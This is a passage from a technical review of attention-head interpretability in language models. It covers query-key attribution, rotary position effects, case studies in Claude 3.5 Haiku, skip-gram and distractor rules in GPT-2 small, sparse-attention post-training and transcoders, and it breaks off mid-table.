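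Position is harder to handle. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the embeddings, so position can appear as ordinary features in the expansion. Pythia, Llama and Gemma models instead use rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors by angles that depend on the token's position. If $R_t$ is the rotation at position $t$, the query-key weight becomes

$$q_{jk}(t-i) = d_j^\top W_Q^\top R_t^\top R_i\, W_K\, d_k$$

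The product $R_t^\top R_i$ depends only on the distance between the tokens, so each feature pair has a separate weight for each distance, and these weights can differ in sign. For example, suppose a query and a key both point along (1, 0) and the encoding rotates them by 60° per token. Their dot product is 1 at the same position, 0.5 one token apart and −1 three tokens apart.

Real heads use many pairs of coordinates that rotate at different speeds, some so slowly that the distance between tokens hardly matters. Still, computing a single table of weights for a rotary model requires choosing a distance. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid this choice by rotating the hidden states instead. This leaves one fixed matrix per head, but makes the vectors that represent a feature depend on position.

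### Why a score does not determine a weight

Attention weights sum to one across the source tokens, so a second high-scoring word would lower the weight on "Vancouver" without changing any term in that token's score. A feature pair that adds 5 to every token's score changes no attention weight, even though it would top a list of terms ordered by size.

Comparisons between two tokens avoid this problem. The logarithm of the ratio of their attention weights equals the difference between their scores:

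$$\ln \frac{a_{t,i}}{a_{t,i'}} = s_{t,i} - s_{t,i'}$$

"Vancouver" receives twice as much attention as the start marker because its score is 0.69 higher, and we can split this 0.69 exactly into contributions from feature pairs. The expansion therefore explains exactly why the head attends more to "Vancouver" than to the start marker, but not why the weight on "Vancouver" is 0.6.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) uses relative attention to compare a token with all the others at once. Relative attention is the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens, so "Vancouver" has a relative attention of 1.79 − 0.55 = 1.24. Any token with more than an equal share of the attention has a positive value, but so do some tokens with less. For example, the start marker has a relative attention of about 0.2 but receives 0.3 of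 the attention, slightly less than an equal share of one third.

Because tokens compete for a head's attention, the reason it attends to one token can lie in other tokens that it does not attend to. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe such a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities are in one country when one of them is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

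To see why, they compared the head's query vectors for countries with its key vectors for cities, after subtracting the average of each group. The average cosine similarity was −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and 0.01 for foreign cities. The foreign city therefore seems to get the most attention mainly because the head suppresses attention to the country's own cities. Splitting only the foreign city's score would probably do little to explain its high attention weight.

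Kamath and colleagues compute attributions, including negative ones, at every source position, but they have no automatic way to pick out the important negative ones and have to look for them by hand. Luger and colleagues likewise examine one pair of tokens at a time, and acknowledge that this would miss any behaviour that depends on competition between tokens, such as attending to one kind of token only when a better one is absent.

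### Three case studies in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues used QK attribution to study how the model answers particular prompts. Earlier work at Anthropic on the Aunt Sally and multiple-choice prompts had already shown which token supplied the answer, but not why the model attended to that token.

**Aunt Sally.** The prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The heads that carry "Sally" to the last token search both for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. The second search depends on a "name of aunt/uncle" feature at "Sally". Other heads had already moved the information needed for this feature from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", by pairing "first name" query features with key features for a title before a name.

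To test this explanation, the researchers chose the heads most responsible for carrying information between the two tokens, about 3–10% of the model's heads. They then removed the "name of aunt/uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where these heads used it to compute attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead.

Kamath and colleagues had to change fewer than half as many heads when they froze the attention patterns of all the others. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads compensate. If so, a feature pair could correctly explain one head's score even though removing the pair from that head alone leaves the answer unchanged.

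A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows why a single top pair can be misleading. When the model reads "Aunt Mary" a second time, "Mary" query features interact with "token after 'Mary'" key features, and "name of aunt/uncle" features interact with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are weak, so the two matches add to the score independently.

In one example, the model is given a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and it answers "B". According to Luger and colleagues, the main pair of features is a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question and a key feature for a correct answer. Kamath and colleagues also found that the bias on the query side interacts with the "correct answer" feature. The heads therefore always have some tendency to attend to correct answers,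 and this tendency is stronger when the model has to choose an option.

In the intervention, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B, in some cases also adding it to the tokens of option A or C. They report that the results support this mechanism. They describe the heads involved as a fairly small group but do not give a number. The explanation covers how the model finds the option it has marked as correct. It does not cover the most interesting step, how the model knows the date, because reconstruction error hides most of what makes the "correct answer" feature active at 1945.

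The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, much of the relevant information comes from features at "banana", which differ little between the two prompts. A sum with frozen attention would therefore list similar inputs for opposite answers.

The difference is in which heads attend to "banana". Concordance heads attend to it when the colour in the question fits, and discordance heads attend to it when the colour does not. The query side has features for the colour, and the key side has features for bananas. The yellow–banana pair raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, while the red–banana pair does the opposite.

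Kamath and colleagues started with the yellow prompt, then increased one "red" feature and decreased one "yellow" feature in the query input to both groups of heads. Attention from the colour to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the answer changed to "No". In further tests, scaling the output of a single head from either group was enough to change the answer, and scaling several had a stronger effect. This contrasts sharply with the Aunt Sally example, although scaling a head's output is a different intervention from removing a feature from its input.

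The same heads also seem to check arithmetic. When the model evaluates whether 18 + 5 = 23, a query feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacts with a key feature for "5". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model computes the sum and then compares it with 23. They call their account of these heads preliminary.

These interventions make the case studies much stronger evidence than a list of large terms. But the researchers chose a handful of prompts, and they expect heads to play other roles elsewhere.

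### From one prompt to a head's general behaviour

Luger and colleagues studied heads on ordinary text and found that attributions on single examples can suggest rules that are too broad. One early head connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776" in 1776. The top pair is a query feature for the three-digit ending and a key feature for "1", which suggests that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that none of the attributions had shown.

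By contrast, the most obvious description of the head behind the multiple-choice answer is too narrow. None of the texts where it attends most strongly are multiple-choice questions. It also helps to classify sentiment and continue dialogues, using entirely different feature pairs for each task. The relevant key features are almost perpendicular in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general function, finding content the model has marked as relevant, though they could not define this precisely enough to test it.

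Feature pairs can also explain attention that makes no sense at the level of words. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the country-and-city head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The top pair was an Ivory Coast query feature and a Zambia key feature that an earlier head had written at "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. Across 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

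### Other ways to split the score

QK attribution needs an existing dictionary of features, and it misses any features the dictionary lacks. Four alternatives differ in how much a researcher has to know in advance.

#### Features chosen by hand

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied a single task in GPT-2 small, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They described each prompt by the repeated name, the other name and the order of the two. For example, they made a feature for "Mary" as the other name by averaging a head's query vectors over the prompts with that property and subtracting the average over all prompts. They did the same for keys, using 20,000 prompts in total.

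Most pairs of these features contributed almost nothing to the attention scores, and the few that mattered were the ones expected from earlier research on this task. This shows that attention scores can have a simple description, but the researchers could choose such effective features only because others had already worked out how GPT-2 small solves the task.

The same study found a problem that could affect QK attribution with learned dictionaries. Both names influence the query vectors of one head in layer 10, but SAEs trained on those vectors consistently learned features for the other name and few for the repeated one. This seems to be because the repeated name's features are slightly smaller. If an input dictionary is missing features in this way, part of a real cause of attention ends up in the error terms.

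#### Contrastive covariances

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, need no dictionary, but they do need matching and non-matching examples of whatever they want to find. For each query $q$, they collect keys $k$ that match it in one respect and keys that do not, and compute

$$\Delta C = \mathrm{average}(q k^\top \mid \text{match}) - \mathrm{average}(q k^\top \mid \text{no match})$$

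If the two sets of keys differ in no other way, other influences cancel out. The singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into pairs of directions, then shows which query and key directions produce the match and how many there are.

In Llama 3.1-8B Instruct, heads that pick out items of a requested category, such as fruits, from a list needed only one dimension for each of the five categories tested. Other prompts put nine objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held one of them. For these prompts, matching by the object's place in the list usually took 2 or 3 dimensions, while matching by its identity took 9 or 10. A match with 9 or 10 dimensions may be awkward for QK attribution, which would have to spread it over many pairs of single directions.

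Lee and colleagues tested the directions by swapping parts of the keys between the correct box and another box. Swapping either the order part or the identity part moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Random directions had a negligible effect. For categories, some of the attention did not move after the swap, so these heads must also use something else.

Researchers can also split an attention score into an order part, an identity part and a remainder. The parts add up exactly, but if the order and identity directions overlap, the overlap is counted in whichever part is removed first. A large remainder shows that something is missing, but not what it is.

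#### Singular vectors of the query-key matrix

The singular value decomposition can also split $W_{QK}$ itself, without examples of a chosen match:

$$s_{t,i} = \sum_k (x_t \cdot u_k)\, \sigma_k\, (v_k \cdot x_i)$$

Here $u_k$ and $v_k$ are paired query and key directions, and the singular value $\sigma_k$ (not a normalisation scale) measures the strength of the pair. An attention head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 of these pairs, far fewer than the thousands of feature pairs that can be active on two tokens.

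These directions might not be meaningful, since the decomposition forces them to be perpendicular. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella tested this by training a small artificial model in which they could see both the features and the head's weights. During training, the singular vectors came to align with the features the head needed, even with 20 feature pairs in a 50-dimensional space. The features also became nearly perpendicular to one another. The researchers prove that alignment is exact for a single pair if the features are spread evenly in all directions.

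Nobody knows the true features in real models, so they tested a prediction instead. If alignment holds, a few singular vectors should account for most of the relative attention. In the Pythia-160M heads that handle the indirect-object task, 1 to 4 were usually enough. This measure can undercount, because it ignores negative terms and stops as soon as the chosen terms reach the total. If two vectors contribute 3 and −2, the total is 1, so it counts only the first. However, a second measure of sparsity gives a similar result, and the effect disappears when the singular vectors are randomly rotated. This is good evidence that the directions are special, but it does not show that each one corresponds to a feature a person could name.

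Franco, Rohr and colleagues test this more directly with a method called ACC++. It pairs each singular vector with each earlier component of the model, estimates how much each pair affects the attention weight, and removes the pairs with the largest effects until the weight falls below a threshold. It recalculates the softmax after each removal, so it accounts for competition between tokens. For the indirect-object task in Gemma-2 2B, the resulting circuits had 215 connections on average, compared with 7,086 for an older version that used a linear substitute for the softmax. ACC++ also defines its candidates more narrowly, so the softmax may explain only part of the improvement.

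A language model then wrote descriptions of the connections. The descriptions fit strongly activating examples better than random ones for 63% of connections in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Comparing against random examples is a fairly weak test, and all the connections came from prompts for one task. The method is still attractive where no good dictionary exists, since it needs only the model's weights and one run per prompt.

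#### Feature tables for Gemma 2

A LessWrong post, *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams*, relies least on text. It lists the largest query-key weights in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, calculated from the model's weights and a public SAE with about 16,000 features. Many of the largest weights link a feature to itself. In one head, a feature for legal terms has a weight of 0.32 with itself, and so does a feature for structured data. The weights between the two are −0.33 and −0.32, so the head would tend not to attend from legal text to structured data, or the reverse.

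The post describes several such groups of four as mutual exclusion. The four weights are nearly equal in size, so a simpler explanation may be that the head has one direction with legal terms at one end and structured data at the other, which would produce all four at once. A singular value decomposition could test this.

It is also unclear how often the model uses these weights, because legal terms and structured data may rarely occur in the same text. In the post, the query-key tables were harder to interpret than the value tables, and many of the automatic feature labels were poor. The analysis omits rotary encoding, so the listed weights apply to a token attending to itself. At other distances they could be smaller or have the opposite sign.

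## Picking the important terms and writing them as rules

Expanding both the attention scores and the value sum gives a full account of an output feature, but it is far too long to read, because a single head in GPT-2 small has about 604 million query-key weights. Friedman and colleagues try to replace it with a short list of if-then rules. Each rule names one feature on a source token and one on the destination token, and predicts that the output feature will be active when both are present.

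### Selecting candidate pairs

The procedure treats each output feature separately and starts from the weights alone:

1. Take the 100 key features with the highest value weights for that output feature.
2. For each of these, take the 100 query features with the highest query-key weights.

This leaves 10,000 pairs, or about one in 60,000. The selection takes little compute because it requires no text, but it assumes that the features that raise the output feature also attract the head's attention. Friedman and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail. For example, an output feature might be active whenever the previous token is an adjective. The head would then attend to the previous token through position features, which need not have high value weights, so step 1 could easily discard them.

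The problem is milder for the Canada feature in the Vancouver example. It contributes 0.30 to the sum, but its query-key weight with the verb feature is slightly negative. A list of rules that requires both weights to be positive would leave out "Canada ... verb", even though Canada supplies more than a third of the final activation.

### Ranking the candidates

The simpler of the two rankings multiplies each pair's value weight by its query-key weight. For the first-layer feature that is active on "then", the published weights give these products:

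| Key feature | Query feature | Value weight | Query-key weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If | then | 0.139 | 0.132 | 0.0183 |
| If | Then | 0.139 | 0.089 | 0.0124 |
| If | you | 0.139 | 0.088 | 0.0122 |
| Both | én | 0.108 | 0.076 | 0.0082 |
| Both | pos69 | 0.108 | 0.074 | 0.0080 |
| Both | pos81 | 0.108 | 0.073 | 0.0079 |

The top pair matches the texts that activate the feature most, such as "If that's his attitude, then". The lower pairs look less useful. "Both" followed by the word fragment "én" must be very rare, so this weight may well be interference. If the labels pos69 and pos81 refer to the 69th and 81st positions, those features can never be active in the 64-token texts that Friedman and colleagues use. This can't be seen from a ranking based only on weights.

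The other ranking uses gradients on a small set of training texts. It multiplies each query-key weight by a mask $m_{jk}$, which is set to 1 and so changes nothing, and then measures how fast the output activation changes as the mask changes. To see what this gradient contains, let $g_i = \sum_k f_k(x_i)\, v_k$ be what source token $i$ would add to the pre-activation if it received all the attention, and let $\bar g = \sum_i a_{t,i}\, g_i$ be the attention-weighted average. Leaving out normalisation and error terms, and provided the output feature is active, the gradient for query feature $j$ and key feature $k$ is

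$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial m_{jk}} = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\,(g_i - \bar g)\; f_j(x_t)\, f_k(x_i)\, q_{jk}$$

In the Vancouver example, $g$ is 1.7 for "Vancouver" and the average is 1.005. The verb–city pair adds 1.80 to the attention score of "Vancouver", so its gradient is 0.6 × (1.7 − 1.005) × 1.80 = 0.75. The gradient is zero for pairs that never occur together in the training texts, which would eliminate pos69 and pos81. It is also zero for a pair that raises every token's score equally.

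Only texts where the output feature is on affect the gradient ranking, because the gradient is zero whenever the feature is off. A pair that is common in those texts can therefore rank high even if it is just as common elsewhere.

### Selecting features by attention alone

Liu and Deng also select features from weights, but they ignore value weights and look only at how a feature directs attention. They compute the attention score between every pair of features, then apply the softmax across all key features, as if each feature were a separate token. A key feature therefore gets a large share only if its score exceeds the others.

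A query specialist is a feature that, in at least one head, gives more than 95% of its simulated attention to the ten key features it attends to most. A key hub is a feature that receives, on average, more than 25% of the simulated attention of the ten query features that attend to it most. Both kinds exist at every depth in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, and a typical feature is a specialist or hub in only a few heads. In the Gemma models, the number of specialists rises and falls every two layers. This matches the models' design, in which layers that attend to nearby tokens alternate with layers that attend to the whole text.

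The simulation is unrealistic because thousands of features compete one at a time, whereas real tokens carry many features at once. Liu and Deng therefore checked their selections by removing each feature in the text that activated it most. They compared the effect with that of removing an unselected feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder vector of similar length. In 35 sets of up to 100 comparisons, removing a query specialist changed the head's attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing the other feature. For key hubs, the median ratio was 9 to 37.

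The ratios are this large partly because the unselected features had so little effect. Still, the selected feature had the larger effect in at least 88% of comparisons in every set, so weights alone can identify features that steer attention. The method is a useful complement to selecting by value weight because it could find features that Friedman and colleagues' first step tends to discard, such as position features or words that draw attention away from more relevant ones. It doesn't show what the head writes once it attends to a token, so it can't produce rules for an output feature by itself.

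### Three kinds of rules

To see where the rules come from, it helps to write the weighted sum as an average. Let $w_i = \exp(s_{t,i})$ be a source token's unnormalised attention, meaning its attention before the softmax divides by the total. Then

$$h_t = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, g_i}{\sum_i w_i} + \text{bias} + \text{error}$$

A source token affects the result through both its attention $w_i$ and its value $g_i$. Friedman and colleagues distinguish three kinds of rules, which correspond to different combinations of the two.

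**Skip-gram rules** have the form "[k] ... [q] → output feature", where the dots stand for any number of tokens. The query feature q on the destination token attends strongly to the key feature k, and k has a positive value weight, so one source token dominates the average and raises it, as in "If ... then". When several rules apply to the same output feature, Friedman and colleagues join them with "or". For example, the feature for texts about cars has rules that combine "vehicle" with "sober" or "cruise", and "truck" with "sober" or "seat".

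First-layer rules translate directly into words. In later layers, a rule may be a longer pattern such as "[a] ... [b] ... [c] → d". If the model has MLP layers, as GPT-2 does, this translation is only approximate.

**Absence rules** describe tokens that stop the output feature from activating. A distractor is a token that receives a lot of attention but has a low value, so it lowers the average. In Friedman and colleagues' example, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English", but "Montreal" followed by "speaks" does not.

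We can add "Montreal" to the Vancouver example. The unnormalised attention is 6 for "Vancouver", 3 for the start marker and 1 for "speaks". Suppose "Montreal" has 12, twice as much as "Vancouver", and that its activation times value weight is −0.2. If we keep the bias at −0.2 and the error at 0.03, the results are:

| Copies of "Montreal" | Attention on "Vancouver" | Attention on "Montreal" | Pre-activation | Activation |
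|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.835 | 0.835 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.71 | −0.016 | 0 |

One copy reduces the activation to about 0.18, and two copies turn the feature off. (If all the error came from "Vancouver", it would shrink along with the attention, and one copy would give 0.16.)

Most of the drop comes from attention shifting from the other tokens to "Montreal". With one copy, "Montreal" contributes −0.2 × 0.55 = −0.11, while the total falls by 0.66. If the value of "Montreal" were zero, the activation would still fall to 0.29. Any extra token lowers the sum if its value is below the current average (1.005 here). A word with a value of 0.3 would raise the "English" feature if it were the only word in the text, but lower it when "Vancouver" is present. Friedman and colleagues count a key feature as a distractor only if its value weight is negative,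 so their definition misses distractors with small positive weights.

**Counting rules** depend on how often something occurs. A head can't count copies of a word by attending to them alone, because an average of identical values is the same however many there are. It also needs to attend to something else, such as the start marker. Suppose each copy of "games" has an unnormalised attention of 1 and a value of 1.0, the start marker has an unnormalised attention of 3 and a value of 0, other tokens receive almost no attention, and the bias is −0.3. One copy gives 0.25 − 0.3 = −0.05, so the feature is off. Two copies give 0.10, three give 0.20 and four give 0.27. The rule is "active if 'games' occurs at least twice", and each further copy adds less than the one before.

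A head can also compare two counts. If one word has a value of 1, another has −1, and each occurrence of either word receives equal attention, the average is positive only when the first word is more common. Friedman and colleagues mention a theoretical construction that uses this method to check whether parentheses balance.

A real feature in head 10 of GPT-2 small's first layer tends to activate more strongly when "games" appears several times. This fits a counting rule, but the evidence is only a few example texts. Texts that repeat "games" probably also contain other words about games, which could raise the activation too. Adding copies of "games" to otherwise unchanged texts would be a better test.

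### Testing skip-gram rules

Friedman and colleagues tested the skip-gram rules on 100 randomly chosen features from each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. A feature's rules predict that the feature is active on a token if at least one query feature is active there and its matching key feature is active on that token or an earlier one. Precision is the share of these predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of actual activations that the rules predict. F1 combines the two.

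The examples came from 50,000 sequences of 64 tokens. According to the main text, the researchers took each feature's 100 strongest activations and 100 random examples where the feature was off, and split them equally between training and evaluation. The appendix gives 150 of each, split into training, validation and test sets. Both versions leave 50 active and 50 inactive examples for the final evaluation, so the difference probably matters little.

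Skip-gram rules were a fairly good approximation overall, and adding rules improved it. The gradient ranking reached higher recall with fewer rules than the weight ranking, but had lower precision. This may be partly because the gradient ranking doesn't penalise pairs that are also common when the feature is off. The scoring may also favour the weight ranking, because Friedman and colleagues set precision to 1 when a list of rules never predicts an activation. A short list of pairs that rarely occur in real text therefore gets perfect precision and very low recall.

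Features in later layers had lower F1 scores and needed more rules. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the input dictionary may be the cause. Another possible reason is that these features depend on combinations of conditions that a single pair can't express.

The paper's abstract concludes that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well, though it doesn't give the score that counts as "well". One hundred rules are far easier to read than 604 million pairs, but they are still a lot for a single feature, and many may be near-duplicates, like the rules for "vehicle" and "vehicles". Some features need only a few rules. For example, a single pair explains most of what the "then" feature does.

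These scores probably overstate how well the rules would work on ordinary text. The inactive examples are random, so few resemble the texts that activate the feature. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this favours recall over precision. Also, half the examples are active, whereas most features are active on very few tokens. Suppose a list of rules detects 90% of activations and wrongly predicts activity on 10% of inactive tokens. Its precision is 90% if half the examples are active, but only about 8% if the feature is active on 1% of tokens.

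The active examples are a feature's strongest activations, so the test also doesn't show whether the same rules explain weak ones. The scoring only distinguishes on from off, so it doesn't measure changes in strength. In the Vancouver example, one copy of "Montreal" removes almost 80% of the activation, but a rule without "Montreal" would still count as correct. Friedman and colleagues chose this scoring for its simplicity. They note that other researchers measure the correlation between predicted and actual activations, or test examples from the full range of strengths.

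### Distractors in GPT-2 small

To look for absence rules, Friedman and colleagues started from each output feature's best skip-gram pair. They then checked whether any other key feature had both a negative value weight and a higher query-key weight with the same query feature.

The paper's abstract says that absence rules occur in over a fourth of features as early as the first layer. The introduction says that over a third of skip-gram features have at least one distractor, and the results section says that a majority do. The share rises in higher layers, so "a majority" may refer to the whole model and the lower figures to the first layer. To choose the best pair, the main text takes the key feature with the highest value weight and then its best query feature, while the appendix takes the pair with the highest product.

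Whichever figure is right, finding a distractor in the weights is weak evidence that it matters. If five other key features have higher query-key weights than the chosen one, and the signs of their value weights are random, there is a 97% chance that at least one of them has a negative value weight.

The distractors do occur in real text, however. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that contain a skip-gram pattern also contain its distractor, and the output feature is less active in those examples on average. Those examples may differ in other ways, so Friedman and colleagues also ran an experiment on first-layer features. For each distractor, they found the token whose embedding activated it most and added one to four copies of this token to the start of texts that contained the skip-gram pattern. The output feature's average activation fell as they added more copies.

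This is much stronger evidence for the absence rules than the weights are, because the rest of the text stays the same. But any added word takes some attention and shifts the later words. Adding ordinary words for comparison would show how much of the drop is specific to distractors.

The feature for "com" at the end of web addresses, mentioned earlier, is a clear example. It is active in "http://video.cnbc.com" but not in "http://twitter.com". The weights for its main rule and its distractor are:

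| Key feature | Value weight | Query-key weight with "com" |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

The word "twitter" acts almost entirely by attracting attention, and how much it attracts also depends on activation strengths. If "com" and both key features have activations of 3, the attention score of "twitter" is 9 × 0.018 = 0.16 higher than that of "://", and "twitter" gets about 18% more attention. With activations of 10, the difference is 1.8, and it gets about six times as much. (Both calculations leave out normalisation and all other feature pairs.)

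Someone who looked only at the texts that activate this feature would probably label it "end of a web address". The exception for addresses that contain "twitter" is hard to notice because those texts don't activate the feature. Friedman and colleagues compare this exception to feature splitting, where an SAE divides one concept among several features. Here the concept would be all web addresses, with those that contain "twitter" split off.

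### More than one feature per token

Each rule uses only one feature on the source token and one on the destination token. Friedman and colleagues give an example in which an "If ... then" feature pair raises the attention score, while a pair of position features lowers it when the two words are far apart. Whether the head attends to "If" depends on the balance between the two pairs, which a list of separate rules can't express.

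The same problem affects the value side. Suppose "Paris" activates the city feature at 4.0 and a France feature at 2.0, and the France feature has a value weight of −0.5 for "English". The city feature adds 1.2 to the value of "Paris" and the France feature subtracts 1.0, leaving 0.2. If "Paris" gets the same attention as "Vancouver" did, the pre-activation is 0.12 − 0.015 − 0.2 + 0.03 = −0.065, so the "English" feature is off, although the rule "city ... verb → English" predicts that it is on. To correct this, we would need a rule for tokens that activate both the city and France features.

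How often this matters depends on whether one pair usually dominates. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives an encouraging example, using features from a crosscoder, a dictionary usually trained on several layers at once. It compares all the active query and key features for two positions in a text and finds that one pair interacts much more strongly than any other. This is only one example, but a single rule would describe it well.

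The paper also separates a head's default behaviour from its response to particular words. It splits every query and key into an average part and a specific part, which divides the attention scores into four components. The component from the two averages shows where the head attends regardless of content, such as the previous few tokens. The component from the two specific parts shows which pairs of tokens have unusually strong attention between them. This split could shorten a list of rules, because the list would need to describe the default only once.

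### Training the model to attend to fewer tokens

Instead of shortening the description, one can change the model so that there is less to describe. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continue training existing models while penalising them for attending to many tokens. Their method adds a gate to each attention weight:

$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} G_{t,i}\; a_{t,i}\; W_V x_i$$

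The gate $G_{t,i}$ is either 0 or 1, and the query and key vectors determine the probability that it is open. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a set limit. It automatically strengthens the penalty on open gates when the loss is below the limit and weakens it when the loss is above.

In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the gates stayed open, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. A 64-token text has 2,080 possible links from a token to itself or an earlier token, so this would leave roughly five open links per head. In OLMo-7B, a larger open model, 0.44% stayed open and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. On a single GPU, training took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 days for OLMo.

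In the weighted sum, every term at a closed gate is exactly zero, so a researcher can skip calculating it. Draye and colleagues measured the benefit on ten attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another on a given prompt. To account for 90% of the attribution between features, the sparse GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original. A key-query pair here is a pair of tokens in one head, not a pair of features. Computing the attributions for one graph took several minutes instead of several hours.

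In the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", features for "large" raise the score of "small" as the next word. Five heads account for 80% of this effect in the sparse model, compared with more than forty heads in the original model. All five move information directly from "large" to the last token. With so few heads, the researchers could trace why they attend to "large". The key vectors depend mainly on features for "opposite" and "large", and the query vectors depend mainly on features for words in quotation marks.

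Absence rules are still necessary with sparse attention because the softmax includes every token and the gates only apply afterwards. A distractor whose gate is closed contributes nothing to the sum, but it can still reduce the attention on other tokens.

The simpler sum also describes a different model. On two standard tasks, only 40–50% of the most important heads in the sparse GPT-2 were also among the most important in the original. For individual links between tokens, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues see this as a natural result of training the model to use simpler circuits, rather than a failure to preserve the old ones. Their method suits someone who can choose which model to use, but if the goal is to explain an existing model, rules from the sparse version are at best hypotheses to test on the original.

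## Extending the sum through MLPs and several layers

After the first layer, the input features come from earlier layers. The city feature at "Vancouver" might depend on that word alone, or on other words that earlier heads attended to. To find out, we write the city feature's activation in terms of its inputs, then do the same for those inputs, until only token embeddings are left. We can do this through attention layers if we freeze the attention weights, but MLP layers need a different approach.

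### Why an MLP breaks the sum

Suppose a neuron with a ReLU receives 2 from the city feature and 1 from a feature for words that follow a preposition, and has a constant of −2.5. Its total input is 0.5, so it outputs 0.5. With either feature alone, it would output zero. The amount the city feature adds therefore depends on the other feature. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, and an SAE feature usually depends on a large share of them.

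One remedy is a local linear approximation. We run the model on a text, record the hidden state $x_0$ that enters the MLP, and take the gradient of the output feature's pre-activation at that point:

$$g = \nabla_x \big(u \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x)\big)\Big|_{x = x_0}$$

As before, $u$ is the output feature's encoder vector. An input feature's weight is the dot product of its decoder vector with the gradient $g$, which replaces the $W_V^\top u$ used for an attention head. In the neuron example, the gradient is 1 for both inputs, and 2 + 1 − 2.5 gives the correct output of 0.5.

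The same linear formula can be inaccurate on other texts. If "Vancouver" no longer follows a preposition, the formula predicts −0.5, while the true output is 0. A gradient taken on this second text would be zero, so the city feature would appear to have no effect. Similarly, in 2024 case studies of one- and two-layer models, the approximation was fairly good on texts that strongly activated the feature under study and poor on other texts.

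*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains why this matters using a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one text might show that this feature activates a later feature. We still wouldn't know whether English surnames also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames sometimes fail to. Averaging over many texts gives a more general answer, but it doesn't show how important the feature is on any particular text.

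### Transcoders

A transcoder avoids the problem by replacing the MLP layer with a wider, sparser one. It has the same form as an SAE but learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input:

$$z_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_j \cdot x + c_j), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = b + \sum_j z_j(x)\, d_j + \varepsilon(x)$$

The training loss has the same form as an SAE's, with $\varepsilon(x)$ now measuring the error in the MLP's output.

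Now take feature $k$ in the transcoder of a later layer. Its pre-activation is $e_k \cdot r + c_k$, where $r$ is the residual stream that the later MLP reads. Since $r$ is a sum of everything that earlier layers have written, the earlier MLP's share of the pre-activation is $e_k \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x)$. Substituting the transcoder gives

$$e_k \cdot \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j \underbrace{z_j(x)}_{\text{depends on the text}}\; \underbrace{(d_j \cdot e_k)}_{\text{fixed}} \;+\; e_k \cdot b \;+\; e_k \cdot \varepsilon(x)$$

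Golimblevskaia and colleagues later built on this split between activations and weights. It has the same form as the value sum for an attention head, but without an attention weight, because an MLP's input and output are at the same token.

A transcoder also contains a ReLU. Ge and colleagues, who developed transcoders independently, explain that this ReLU causes no trouble because it acts on individual features, which are sparse and often have a describable meaning. We can therefore stop at each feature and treat it as a step in the explanation. The weight between two steps is the same on every text. If a feature was the main cause of a later feature on one text, we can expect it to activate the later feature again, unless other features lower the sum.

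The sum describes the transcoder, which only approximates the MLP, and the approximation error goes into $\varepsilon(x)$. Dunefsky and colleagues compared this error with that of SAEs trained on MLP outputs, using GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. All the transcoders and SAEs had 32 features per dimension and were trained on 60 million tokens. At a given number of active features, transcoders raised the model's prediction loss no more than SAEs did, and often less. The comparison may favour transcoders, because the researchers tuned the learning rate on them and used the same rate for the SAEs.

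They also checked whether transcoder features are as easy to understand as SAE features. They took 50 random features of each kind from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, shuffled them, and judged each one from the examples that activated it most strongly, without knowing which kind it was.

| Judgment | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
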